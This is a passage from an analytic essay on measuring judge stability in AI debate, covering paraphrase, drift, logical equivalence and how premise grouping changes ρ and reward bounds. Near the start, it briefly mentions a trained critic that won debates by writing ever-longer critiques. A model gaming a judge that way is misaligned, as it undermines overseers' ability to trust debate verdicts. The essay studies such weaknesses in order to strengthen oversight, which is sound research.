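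A judge might form an overall impression, perhaps from length or tone, and decide from that rather than from the subclaims. When asked for credences, such a judge produces ones that fit the impression. Something like this may have helped the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained, which won by writing longer and longer critiques. An experimenter can look for it by comparing the verdict with the credences. A doctor who has the four original credences and thinks the conclusion is true exactly when all four subclaims are true must, to be consistent, give the conclusion a probability between 0.78 and 0.90. If the doctor says 0.5, something other than those credences is affecting the verdict.

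This problem affects an experiment in which people read the full text, but prover-estimator debate avoids it because its judge never has to evaluate a whole argument.

### Small in words, in content or in effect

K has no value until someone chooses the distance d, which could measure the change in the words, the content or the reader's credences.

The number of changed words doesn't depend on the judge, but it is small even when changing one word reverses the meaning. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point while presenting a method that finds small edits to fool text classifiers.

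A distance based on content compares what two texts claim. It puts "The trial was not randomised" far from the original and "Chance decided which patients got the drug" close to it. It can also expose an unstable judge. Simple arithmetic shows that the two versions in Zhang and colleagues' prompts give the same information, so a change in advice counts against the model. However, someone has to decide what each text claims, and the result is often "same" or "different" rather than a number. If the only distances are 0 and 1, the condition with K requires identical credences for texts with the same content, but K = 1 allows any change for all other pairs.

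The third option defines the distance between two texts as the largest change in any of the reader's credences. K is then 1 by definition, which removes the gap between text and probabilities but leaves little to test.

Suppose a judge reads "Chance decided which patients got the drug", takes it to mean that the researchers were careless, and lowers the credence in randomisation from 0.97 to 0.10. Measured by this judge's own credences, the edit has a size of 0.87. That puts it outside any reasonable neighbourhood, so the misreading doesn't count against the judge's stability. The more erratically a judge reads, the fewer edits qualify as small. If the judge also treats errors as independent, the verdict can never move by more than q times the distance, so every such judge passes the stability test, however badly they read.

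### Taking credences from other readers

One solution is to measure the size of the edit by its effect on people other than the judge. If the same rewording lowers the average probability given by a panel of twenty doctors from 0.97 to 0.95, the edit is small, and the judge whose probability fell to 0.10 fails the stability test.

The experimenter has to average the sizes of the changes, because otherwise ten doctors whose probabilities rise by 0.3 would cancel out ten whose probabilities fall by 0.3. Readers also give slightly different answers when they see the same text twice. The experimenter should measure that variation and allow for it, or the measured distance between two identical texts will be greater than zero.

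A panel can't reveal a weakness that it shares with the judge. All seven models in Zhang and colleagues' study rated the proposed action as riskier, on average, when the prompt mentioned the chance of failure. If six of them had served as the panel for the seventh, their ratings would have made the rewording look like a change in the evidence.

Another remedy is to show readers each line on its own, so that the tone of the other lines can't affect their credences. This works for rewording a single line, but not for reordering or omitting lines, because those changes can't be shown in isolation. It also matters whose credences the experimenter collects. The judge who misread "Chance decided" would probably misread it in isolation too, so using that judge's credences would still excuse the mistake.

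Asking each question in a separate session doesn't guarantee consistent probabilities either. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) questioned 15 models this way about the next day's stock returns. They then calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the stated probabilities, which is zero if the probabilities are consistent. In one case a model gave two neighbouring ranges of returns probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase this kind of inconsistency tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar also caution that a model's stated probabilities may not match its beliefs in any meaningful sense. The same doubt applies to any attempt to measure c(a) by asking a model for it.

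For rewordings of a single line, it seems best to combine the two remedies by using other readers and showing them only that line. For edits that work across several lines, the panel has to read the whole argument, and the experimenter has to accept the risk of shared bias.

### Fairness between similar people

Research on fair classification has faced a similar problem. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a system which sorts people, for example to decide who sees a credit card offer, should treat similar people similarly. Their system M gives each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, and it is fair if

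D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y.

D is the distance between the two distributions. For a yes-or-no outcome, it can be the difference in the probability of yes. The distance d measures how much the two people differ for the task at hand. If we replace people with texts and outcomes with verdicts, this becomes a stability condition for a judge.

Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric d, or a civil rights organisation to propose it, rather than let the company that classifies people choose it. They wanted the metric to be public and open to revision, and they called justifying access to it one of the most challenging parts of their framework. An experimenter following their example would fix the distance between arguments before seeing any verdicts, without using the judge under test.

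A system that treats everyone identically satisfies the fairness condition, just as a judge who gives every argument 0.5 is perfectly stable. Dwork and colleagues therefore looked for the most useful system among those that satisfy the condition. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025), which applies the idea to language models' answers to medical questions, also requires dissimilar cases to receive different predictions. A judge experiment could likewise include edits that ought to change the verdict, such as the inserted "not".

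*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that expert scores for a small sample of pairs cannot guarantee the condition for every pair in the population. There are far more ways to reword an argument than any panel could score, so a judge experiment can support a claim about the kinds of edits it sampled but not about every nearby text.

Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, tried to learn from people when two texts should count as similar. They generated pairs of online comments that differed in the demographic group they mentioned, then asked crowd workers whether a filter for toxic comments should treat the two alike. In a test set of 500 pairs, each judged by five workers, the majority said yes for 78.8%. The team also trained a model on 5,490 labelled pairs to predict the workers' answers.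 Its best balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on similar and on dissimilar pairs, was 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The workers often disagreed. The team collected two more opinions on 500 doubtful pairs that one worker and the model had both called similar, and the majority reversed the label for 47% of them. Some disputed edits were tiny. Replacing "boys" with "Hindus" in a comment that teased "you boys" for not fishing on vacation made it sound like mockery of a religious group.

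Whether two texts count as similar also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Dorner and colleagues give the example of two biographies that differ only in gender, which an employer may treat as similar but a dating site may not. In the drug argument, changing "40 in 1,000" to "about 40 in 1,000" may be trivial to a doctor choosing a treatment but important to a statistician checking whether the difference could be due to chance.

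Dorner and colleagues partly avoided circularity by asking whether two texts should receive the same treatment, rather than measuring how people reacted to each. Someone more alarmed by a 40% chance of failure than by a 60% chance of success may still agree, on seeing both, that they deserve the same response. Zhang and colleagues relied on this kind of judgement when two annotators checked that each pair of prompts described the same decision.

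### Forecasters and reworded questions

Researchers who test forecasting models have run the simplest version of the experiment, in which the text is a single question and the model's probability serves as the verdict. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) wanted to find errors in models whose answers nobody can check yet. If a model gives different probabilities for two questions about the same event, at least one answer is wrong.

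Fluri and colleagues took 104 forecasting questions, had GPT-4 write three paraphrases of each, and removed invalid paraphrases by hand. One question was whether Cavendish bananas' share of global exports would fall below 50% by 2035. For each question, they recorded the largest gap between any two of a model's forecasts for the same event. This gap exceeded 0.2 for 30.8% of questions with GPT-3.5-turbo and for 12.5% with GPT-4. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of these large gaps. They acknowledge that some paraphrases that passed their check could still plausibly describe different events.

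They also asked the models to restate each question in a standard form before answering, but the gaps didn't clearly shrink, partly because a model's restatements did not always match. Zhang and colleagues had more success standardizing probabilities, which have an obvious standard form that ordinary sentences usually lack. This cut changes in advice from 34.2% to 6.7%.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, set an explicit tolerance. They calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting on the inconsistency. For two wordings with forecasts p and q, this comes to

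−2 log(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))),

and a pair fails if the result is 0.01 or more. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 just fail. Near certainty the test is stricter: 0.97 and 0.93 pass, but 0.97 and 0.92 fail. The doctor's drop from 0.90 to 0.80 scores 0.02, so it would fail if the two wordings really meant the same thing.

OpenAI's o1-mini failed 53% to 61% of the paraphrase checks, depending on the set of questions and the measure of inconsistency. A language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked them, so some failures may come from bad paraphrases.

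Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster passes every paraphrase check if it answers 50% to every question. They also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to agree across related questions. The adjustments made it more consistent on the checks they targeted, but not reliably more accurate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes a related problem, in which larger models seemed more coherent partly because they were becoming "confidently degenerate". A judge whose credences barely move after an edit may likewise be ignoring the text.

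Later results on forecasters are mixed. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reran Paleka and colleagues' checks on a small model before and after training it to forecast. After training, inconsistency on the trading measure was 15% lower overall but higher on some checks, notably the one that compares a question with its negation. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) concludes that most models' probability estimates are already robust to changes in the prompt. It judges robustness by whether calibration, the match between stated probabilities and the frequency of events over many questions, stays stable. Calibration can stay stable even when individual forecasts change, which matters for debate because a judge gives a verdict on one argument at a time.

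The choice of edits can matter as much as the choice of model. Fluri and colleagues also tested a classifier that reads the facts of a legal case and predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. When they paraphrased one fact at random, the prediction flipped only in cases where the predicted probability was already close to 50%. Paraphrasing the fact to which the classifier gave the most attention flipped half of its predictions of no violation. An estimate of K from random edits would have missed almost all of this sensitivity.

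## Paraphrase: rewording that is meant to keep the meaning

In the forecasting experiments, a changed answer counted against a model only if the two questions were valid paraphrases, so people or models had to remove invalid paraphrases. The definition of a paraphrase determines which ones they should have removed.

Under the strict definition, two texts are paraphrases if each entails the other. One text entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. Strict paraphrases are therefore true in exactly the same situations, and a reader with consistent credences must give both the same credence. A strict paraphrase would be at distance zero from the original, and any change in the verdict would be the judge's error.

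Linguists usually don't require a paraphrase to have exactly the same meaning as the original. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) accept texts with approximately the same meaning, which they call quasi-paraphrases. Their definition allows differences in connotation and in modality, the part of meaning that words like "may" and "must" carry. A sentence saying that buses "seat 40 students each" can therefore be paraphrased to say that they "cram in" 40 students each, or that they "might accommodate" that many.

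They list 25 kinds of change that produce quasi-paraphrases and had two annotators judge ten sentence pairs of each kind. The table gives their examples of some of these kinds and how often the annotators accepted pairs of each.

| Kind of change | Illustration | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Google bought YouTube / Google acquired YouTube | 95% |
| Active to passive | Pat loves Chris / Chris is loved by Pat | 85% |
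| General for specific | this Saturday / this weekend | 80% |
| Modality | Google must buy YouTube / Google bought YouTube | 80% |
| Likely consequence | Google is in talks to buy YouTube / Google bought YouTube | 70% |
| Approximate number | at least 23 soldiers / about 25 soldiers | 95% |

Each kind received twenty judgements, so a difference of five percentage points is a single judgement. The annotators accepted changes of modality almost as often as the switch to the passive, which rarely affects meaning. They also accepted nearly all the approximate numbers. Changing 23 to 25 increases it by 9%, and a similar increase in the 40 heart attacks among treated patients would remove about a sixth of the drug's benefit.

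Readers don't apply the strict definition when asked whether two sentences mean the same. In *Annotating and analyzing the interactions between meaning relations*, Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch (2019) showed crowd workers 520 pairs of sentences and asked, in separate tasks, whether the two had approximately the same meaning and whether one made the other true. The workers labelled 160 pairs as paraphrases. They found entailment in 195 pairs, but it was mutual in only about half of these, so by the workers' own votes at least 60 or so of the paraphrases were not mutually entailing.

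The loose definition always needs a purpose and a threshold, and researchers choose these differently. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, use model-written paraphrases to test software that compares texts, and set their threshold at an average human similarity rating of 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, object to asking about similarity because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked people whether a change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and required an average of 4.

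Two programs that fool text classifiers by swapping words for supposed synonyms scored 3.28 and 2.70 on this question. The higher-scoring program changed a film review's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When Morris and colleagues tightened that program's checks on meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so much of the instability it had seemed to expose came from edits that were not paraphrases.

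### Paraphrases written by language models

A list of permitted changes cannot replace a check on meaning. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) sets out the Extended Paraphrase Typology, which has 25 basic types and records whether each preserves the sense. Swapping habitual synonyms preserves it, but swapping words that are equivalent only in a particular context may or may not, and the same is true of several other types.

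*Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) illustrates paraphrase types with a sentence about people who advertised a ship's cargo for sale. In the paraphrase, "the cargo" becomes "the explosives" and the words "he added" disappear. The two sentences may describe the same event, but the paraphrase adds the fact that the ship carried explosives and no longer attributes the claim to a speaker. Jhang's experiments suggest that attribution alone can change a model's probabilities by several percentage points.

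Meier and colleagues also asked a 2023 version of ChatGPT for ten specific types of paraphrase, and 15 annotators checked the 500 results. The model succeeded 82% of the time when asked to change the order of words, 78% when asked to substitute a word with a similar meaning in context, and only 38% when asked to change how clauses are nested. Newer models may do better, but Meier and colleagues suspect that models asked simply to paraphrase keep using the same few types. A judge who is stable under such paraphrases has mostly been tested on swapped words and reordered phrases.

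### Background knowledge

Whether two texts entail each other can depend on what the reader knows. "The drug cut heart attacks by a third" and "The drug prevented 20 heart attacks per 1,000 patients" are interchangeable for a reader who knows that 60 in 1,000 untreated patients had a heart attack, because a third of 60 is 20. Without this base rate, "by a third" could describe a fall from 3 in 1,000 to 2, which prevents one heart attack per 1,000 patients. "20 per 1,000" could describe a fall from 400 to 380, a cut of 5%.

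Call the background knowledge K, and suppose that texts A and B agree in every situation in which K is true. A reader who is certain of K must give them equal credences. A reader who is unsure of K may give them different credences, but only within a limit:

|P(A) − P(B)| ≤ 1 − P(K).

This holds because A and B can differ only where K is false. A doctor who is 95% sure of the base rate can consistently hold credences in A and B up to 0.05 apart, while someone who is 50% sure can hold credences up to 0.5 apart. The same rewording can therefore be a small change for one judge and a large one for another, even if both reason perfectly.

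The drug argument includes the base rate in its second subclaim, so the two phrasings are interchangeable in that argument until another edit removes the figure. An experimenter has to check a paraphrase against the whole edited argument, because checking the sentence alone would miss that removal.

Paraphrases often depend on outside knowledge. In one of two standard collections that Bhagat and Hovy sampled, 32% of the differences between matched phrases relied on it, as when "the government" became "Bush". In the other, the share was 6%.

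### Rewordings that look harmless

Hedges are words such as "may" and "suggests" that limit how firmly a writer commits to a claim. Changing "The trial shows that the drug works" to "The trial suggests that the drug works" alters one word but makes the evidence sound weaker. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often language models change certainty when they paraphrase. They asked five models to paraphrase 397 scientific findings and used another model to compare how certain each original and its paraphrase sounded. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the original. Across the study's scientific and medical tasks, most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. One radiology report listed a lung disease among several possible explanations for what the scan showed, but the paraphrase named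 it as the cause.

These percentages count slight differences along with large ones, so they don't measure how much a reader's credence would change. The 129 people who compared pairs of texts for certainty also agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average share of paraphrases that altered certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% when the models were told to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. Increases and decreases in certainty also became about equally common.

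Hedges also make credences harder to measure. "The difference is probably not chance" is easier to believe than "The difference is not chance", but it supports the conclusion less. If the experimenter asks about the edited sentence, the doctor's credence may rise while the verdict falls. The experimenter therefore has to ask about the original subclaim in both conditions.

Swapping quantifiers such as "some", "many" and "most" can change which conclusions follow. If 25 of 60 studies favour a drug, it is true that many do but false that most do. A conclusion that requires a majority would follow from "most" but not from "many".

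Words for probability and frequency depend on conventions that readers may not share. In European medicine leaflets, a "common" side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people. A patient who doesn't know this may imagine a much larger share, so replacing the figures with "common" keeps the meaning for a pharmacist but may change it for the patient.

A paraphrase can add a claim by introducing a causal verb. Changing "Treated patients had fewer heart attacks" to "The drug prevented heart attacks" adds the claim that the drug caused the difference. That inference is reasonable after a properly randomised trial, but if patients chose their own treatment, the healthier ones may have chosen the drug. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) cites a study by Sumner and colleagues of news about health research that had found only correlations. When the university's press release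 overstated the causal claim, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not.

Replacing a technical term with an everyday one can affect a different subclaim. Someone simplifying "The trial was randomised" might write "The researchers picked the patients at random". Randomisation determines which patients in the trial get the drug, whereas random picking determines who enters the trial. The new wording gives readers an unfounded reason to think that the trial's patients resemble the hospital's own, which raises the credence in the fourth subclaim as well.

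Models that check paraphrases can miss such changes, especially when the surrounding text is also reworded. Kaliutau took 80 passages and changed one expression in each, for example "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly". Four models then checked whether the altered passage kept the meaning of the original, which it never did. In some trials the rest of the passage stayed the same. In others, a model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The checkers saw this reworded version both with and without a short checklist that mentioned qualifications, frequency, scope and causation. The table shows the share of altered passages each checker approved.

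| Checker | Only the expression changed | Rest reworded too | Rest reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

In one case DeepSeek labelled a change from "often" to "always" as minor and approved the passage. With the checklist, it rejected the same passage. Kaliutau did not test whether the checklist also makes checkers reject good paraphrases of whole passages, so the last column may overstate the checklist's benefit.

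### A key term in two premises

An argument often connects its premises by repeating a term, and a paraphrase can break this connection without changing what any sentence means. Take this argument:

1. Every patient on this ward has had a myocardial infarction.
2. The hospital gives the drug to everyone who has had a myocardial infarction.
3. So the hospital gives the drug to every patient on this ward.

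A myocardial infarction is a heart attack. Suppose an editor changes the first line to "Every patient on this ward has had a heart attack" and leaves the second alone. The argument is unchanged for a doctor, but a reader who doesn't know the medical term needs a further premise, that every heart attack is a myocardial infarction. If this reader is certain of both stated premises but gives the missing one a credence of 0.7, the argument's support for the conclusion drops from 1 to 0.7. In the terms of debate theory, the conclusion now needs three subclaims instead of two, so ρ rises from 2 to 3.

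A looser substitution breaks the argument for the doctor as well. "Cardiac event" includes heart attacks but also other conditions, such as some abnormal heart rhythms. If the first line becomes "Every patient on this ward has had a cardiac event", it is still true, but the second line no longer covers everyone the first describes. Changing both lines repairs the inference, but the second line then means that the hospital gives the drug to everyone who has had a cardiac event, which is false if the hospital reserves it for heart attacks. Yet Bhagat and Hovy's annotators accepted this kind of change, from a specific term to a general one, 80% of the time.

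Sometimes a paraphrase exposes an inference that was already faulty. Suppose someone argues that a drug made a significant difference, and that doctors should prescribe any drug that makes a significant difference. "Significant" may mean "unlikely to be chance" in the first statement and "large enough to matter" in the second. If an editor writes out the statistical meaning in the first statement, readers can see that the two statements don't connect. An experimenter who counts it as instability when a judge then rates the argument lower would be penalising the judge for reading more accurately.

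### Drift through repeated paraphrase

Mutual entailment is transitive. If A and B entail each other, and B and C do too, then so do A and C, as long as the background knowledge stays the same. Loose paraphrase need not be transitive. If a test accepts any rewording that moves a credence by at most 0.05, five accepted rewordings in a row can move it by 0.25.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English texts 15 times, each time starting from the previous output. In one original paragraph, Australia is "the best country in the world". In the second version it "is considered the best country", in the third it is "often regarded as the best country", and in the fourth "often viewed as one of the best countries". The fifth version's closing claim is that Australia is "truly one of the most remarkable places in the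 world". Each version could pass as a paraphrase of the one before. But many countries can be among the most remarkable, so evidence that another country is better would refute the original and not the fifth version.

In this experiment, most chains soon alternated between two similar versions, and most of the loss of similarity to the original came in the first round. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, ran chains of 50 rephrasings and found that whether a chain settles down depends partly on how the model chooses its words. Chains typically fell into short cycles when the model always took the most probable next word, but they produced many more distinct sentences and took longer to repeat one when it chose with some randomness.

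A cycle of paraphrases can be stable without being faithful to the original. In one of Geng and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.1 rephrased "We begin with a prologue" as "The story commences with a prologue", then as "The narrative begins with a prologue", and then alternated between the two. The first rephrasing dropped the "we", and it never returned. An experimenter who compared each version in the cycle with the one two rounds earlier would see no change.

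Other chains go on losing content. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models rephrase 30 news articles 100 times, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. They split the outputs into individual claims and checked each against the original article. The share of supported claims fell steadily and had not clearly levelled off by the hundredth round. Repeated translation could do more damage. One article reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had fallen and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten translations into Thai and back, the text described a $50,000 fine for a bus, and after a hundred, it described $50,000 in compensation for a small car.

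The second version in that chain still had the driver, the fine and the slab. The main change was that the car was now worth "up to" £50,000. Most readers would probably have accepted it as a paraphrase.

Drift adds up fastest when the changes mostly go in one direction. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports five times in a row. After one round, 20% of Claude Haiku 4.5's versions sounded more certain than the original, and after five rounds 40% did, while the share that sounded less certain hardly changed. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. The researchers suggest that the radiology sentences had more uncertainty to lose, since they contained about three times as many words expressing it.

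Recursive debate could produce chains of this kind without any experimenter, because the debaters may restate the disputed subclaim in every round. The judge sees only the last version. If the wording has drifted, the judge may rule correctly on a claim that the conclusion no longer depends on. Checking each restatement against the previous one would not prevent this, so someone has to compare the final wording with the first.

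## Logical equivalence: the same truth conditions in a different form

Two sentences can entail each other, and so meet the strict standard for a paraphrase, even when their forms differ. In standard logic, "If the trial was randomised, the two groups were alike" is true in exactly the same situations as "If the two groups were not alike, the trial was not randomised". Logicians call such sentences logically equivalent. An experimenter could set the distance between any two logically equivalent arguments to zero, as with strict paraphrases.

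Probability theory supports this proposal. No claim can be more probable than one it entails. Equivalent claims entail each other, so a consistent reader gives them equal credences. A reader who doesn't can be led to accept bets that are certain to lose money overall. Suppose a doctor gives the first sentence above a credence of 0.9 and the second 0.6. The doctor buys a ticket from a bettor for 90 cents that pays a dollar if the first is true, and sells the bettor one for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the second is true. Either both tickets pay or neither does, so the doctor loses 30 cents in both cases.

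The idea also gives a distance between nearly equivalent claims, which is the probability that exactly one of them is true. This distance is a pseudometric, and a consistent reader's credences in two claims never differ by more than the distance between them. As with any distance based on credences, the probabilities would have to come from readers other than the judge.

### When every theorem is the same claim

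Many philosophers identify the meaning of a claim with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. A mathematical truth could not have been false, so it is true in every world. On this view, "seven is prime", "2 + 2 = 4" and every other mathematical truth have the same meaning. All mathematical falsehoods share another meaning, because they are true in no world.

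Logical equivalence fails as a measure of how much a proof has changed. An editor could delete every line except the theorem, or replace each line with "2 + 2 = 4", and the result would be at distance zero from the original. A judge who accepts the full proof but doubts the bare theorem would count as unstable, even though a careful judge should respond that way.

The classical theory of semantic information, which Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel developed in the 1950s, has the same feature. It measures the information in a sentence s as 1 − P(s), or as −log₂ P(s). A sentence with a probability of 1/4 scores 3/4 on the first measure and 2 bits on the second. A theorem has a probability of 1 and scores zero on both. Sequoiah-Grayson notes in *Information Flow and Impossible Situations* (2006) that Carnap and Bar-Hillel allowed for a separate "psychological information", on which a logical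 truth could score above zero, but did not develop it.

Debate needs something like psychological information. Breaking a mathematical claim into steps adds nothing to its truth conditions and helps only because the judge could not see the answer at once. The theory of prover-estimator debate also relies on this kind of information. In the obfuscated argument about a number's factors, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the estimator be slightly unsure about every range in which a factor might lie. Yet each range contains a factor in every possible world or in none, so the usual rules of probability would require a credence of 0 or 1. ρ-stability therefore belongs to a theory whose players have not worked out everything that follows from what they know.

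### Equivalence that is hard to compute and easy to miss

For sentences built from simple claims with "and", "or" and "not", we can test equivalence by checking every combination of true and false. Four simple claims have 16 combinations, and thirty have over a billion. Faster methods work in many cases, but nobody knows one that is fast in all of them. Amgoud, Besnard and Vesic (2014), in *Equivalence in logic-based argumentation*, point out that even checking whether something is a valid argument takes two hard tests. Testing whether the premises are consistent is NP-complete, and testing whether the conclusion follows is co-NP-complete. No fast general method is known for either class of problem.

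Equivalence is harder to check for sentences with "every" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is logically true. No procedure can decide equivalence either, because a sentence is logically true exactly when it is equivalent to a logical truth such as "The trial was randomised or it was not". A program can search for a proof that two sentences are equivalent, but if it hasn't found one, we can't always tell whether no proof exists or the search needs more time.

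These limits would rarely matter to someone editing four lines about a heart drug, but the reader's limits matter more. No human reader is close to being logically omniscient, which would mean believing everything that follows from his or her beliefs. "No patient who had a heart attack failed to miss a dose" is equivalent to "Every patient who had a heart attack missed a dose", but many people will need to read the first version twice. If a judge's verdict changes between these two, the judge has made a mistake that a minute's thought would have prevented. It seems unfair to call it a mistake when a judge misses an equivalence that takes an hour of algebra to establish.

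An experimenter could allow for this by defining the distance between two forms as the smallest number of simple moves that turn one into the other, such as swapping the two sides of an "and" or cancelling a double negative. Every move preserves truth conditions and can be reversed, so the count satisfies all the conditions for a metric. A theorem would then be many moves from "2 + 2 = 4". The weakness is that someone has to choose the list of moves, and a doctor may need five steps where a logician needs one.

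### Finer standards of sameness

Philosophers have proposed several standards, called hyperintensional, that can distinguish claims that are true in the same possible worlds. The last three rows of the table are examples.

| Standard | Two sentences are the same if | Treats as the same | Keeps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | they are true in the same worlds | "Seven is prime" / "2 + 2 = 4" | "Seven is prime" / "The trial was randomised" |
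| Intensional isomorphism | they have the same structure, and each pair of matching parts is equivalent | "The figure is triangular" / "The figure is trilateral" | "Seven is prime" / "2 + 2 = 4" |
| Structured propositions | they combine the same objects, properties and relations in the same arrangement | "He had a heart attack" / "He had a myocardial infarction" | "A and B" / "B and A" |
| Exact truthmakers | exactly the same facts would make them true, and the same facts would make them false | "A and B" / "B and A" | "A" / "A, or both A and B" |

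Carnap introduced intensional isomorphism in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947) to explain how someone can believe one sentence and not another that is logically equivalent to it. "Triangular" and "trilateral" pass his test because any figure with three angles also has three sides. Someone who thinks that having three angles and having three sides are different properties will say that sentences that differ only in these words express different structured propositions. On the truthmaker approach, which Kit Fine developed, changing the order of a conjunction doesn't change a sentence's content, but adding an extra subject does. "The trial was randomised, or it was randomised and large" is true in the same worlds as "The trial was randomised", but the trial's size is among the facts that could make the longer sentence true.

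Other philosophers add impossible worlds, in which some logical or mathematical falsehoods hold. A reader who has not worked out whether a number is prime can then treat both answers as open. How finely this approach separates claims depends on which impossible worlds it admits. If it admits all of them, every difference in form can become a difference in meaning.

None of these standards settles what a judge should treat as the same. Carnap's standard and the structured one both treat "A and B" as different from "B and A", although swapping the order shouldn't change anyone's credence. Both can also treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same, but not every reader will. Benson Mates raised the general difficulty in 1950, when he pointed out that however close two sentences are in meaning, someone can still wonder whether everyone who believes one believes the other. An experimenter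 can use a standard of sameness to decide which changes of credence count as mistakes, but readers may still make those mistakes.

### Merging and splitting premises

The stability condition from debate theory also depends on an argument's form. Suppose a conclusion needs ten premises, all of them true, so ρ is 10. If an editor joins the premises with "and" into one long premise, their combined content stays the same, but the conclusion now depends on a single subclaim, so ρ is 1. Measured by ρ alone, the argument has become ten times more stable.

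Joining the premises moves their error into the single long premise. Suppose each of the ten original premises has a 0.02 probability of being wrong. If they are kept separate, the conclusion can be wrong with a probability of up to 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The long premise is false if any of its parts is false, so its own probability of error can be as high as 0.2, and the limit for the conclusion is 1 × 0.2. If the errors are independent, both versions give 0.18.

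Comparing ρ between two versions of an argument is therefore misleading unless we also compare ε, the error in each premise. An experimenter who assumed that every premise had an error of 0.02, regardless of length, would conclude that the merged argument is wrong at most 2% of the time.

Merging does not help an honest prover either. If the judge can't answer the long premise as a whole, the debate has to split it again later. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability at every point the debate might reach, so this later split brings ρ back to 10 for the whole debate. The honest prover's guaranteed reward over d levels is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/100 with ten separate premises and one level. Splitting the merged premise later adds a level, which reduces the reward to 1/1,000.

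The same formula shows how much the grouping of a proof's steps can matter. Each row below describes the same proof of 1,024 steps, all of them necessary.

| How the proof is split | ρ | Levels | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into 1,024 steps at once | 1,024 | 1 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Into 32 parts, twice | 32 | 2 | 1 in 32,768 |
| Into 4 parts, five times | 4 | 5 | 1 in 4,096 |
| Into halves, ten times | 2 | 10 | 1 in 2,048 |

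The guarantee varies by a factor of 512 even though the steps stay the same. If arguments at distance zero should be equally easy to defend in a debate, logical equivalence is the wrong test for distance zero.

Mathematics may not need this kind of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write proofs of mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. The grouping would no longer affect whether a proof passes, because the computer checks every step.

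### Formal measures of similar arguments

Researchers who build formal models of argument have reason to ask when two arguments are the same, because in some of these models every objection to a claim lowers the claim's strength. If one objection appears in three equivalent forms, the claim loses more strength than it should.

Amgoud and colleagues define an argument as a finite set of premises and a conclusion. The premises must be consistent, the conclusion must follow from them with certainty, and no premise may be superfluous. Most debates are less strict, and their subclaims often only make a conclusion likely. Under this definition, if an editor deletes a premise, the rest is no longer an argument for the same conclusion, so the theory doesn't define a distance for that edit.

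They give three definitions of equivalent arguments:

- The premises are identical and the conclusions are logically equivalent.
- The premises are logically equivalent and the conclusions are identical.
- Both the premises and the conclusions are logically equivalent.

They adopt the last definition, which covers the other two. It requires each premise in one argument to have its own equivalent premise in the other. Checking only whether the two sets of premises have the same consequences would be simpler, but it gives odd results. In *Measuring Similarity between Logical Arguments*, Amgoud and David (2018) point out that "It is a bird, and if it is a bird it flies" has the same consequences as "It flies, and if it flies it is a bird". Yet the two rules are different, and an opponent would attack them in different ways.

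Under one-by-one matching, a merged premise is not equivalent to its separate parts, so merging premises counts as a real change, as it does for ρ.

Amgoud and David also measure degrees of similarity. One of their measures, for arguments that have at least one premise, is

S(a, b) = σ × (shared premises ÷ distinct premises) + (1 − σ) × C.

Premises count as shared if they are logically equivalent. "Distinct premises" is the number of different premises across the two arguments. C is 1 if the conclusions are equivalent and 0 otherwise, and σ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the premises.

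Take this small argument:

1. The trial was randomised.
2. Its patients resemble ours.
3. If the trial was randomised and its patients resemble ours, its result holds here.
4. So its result holds here.

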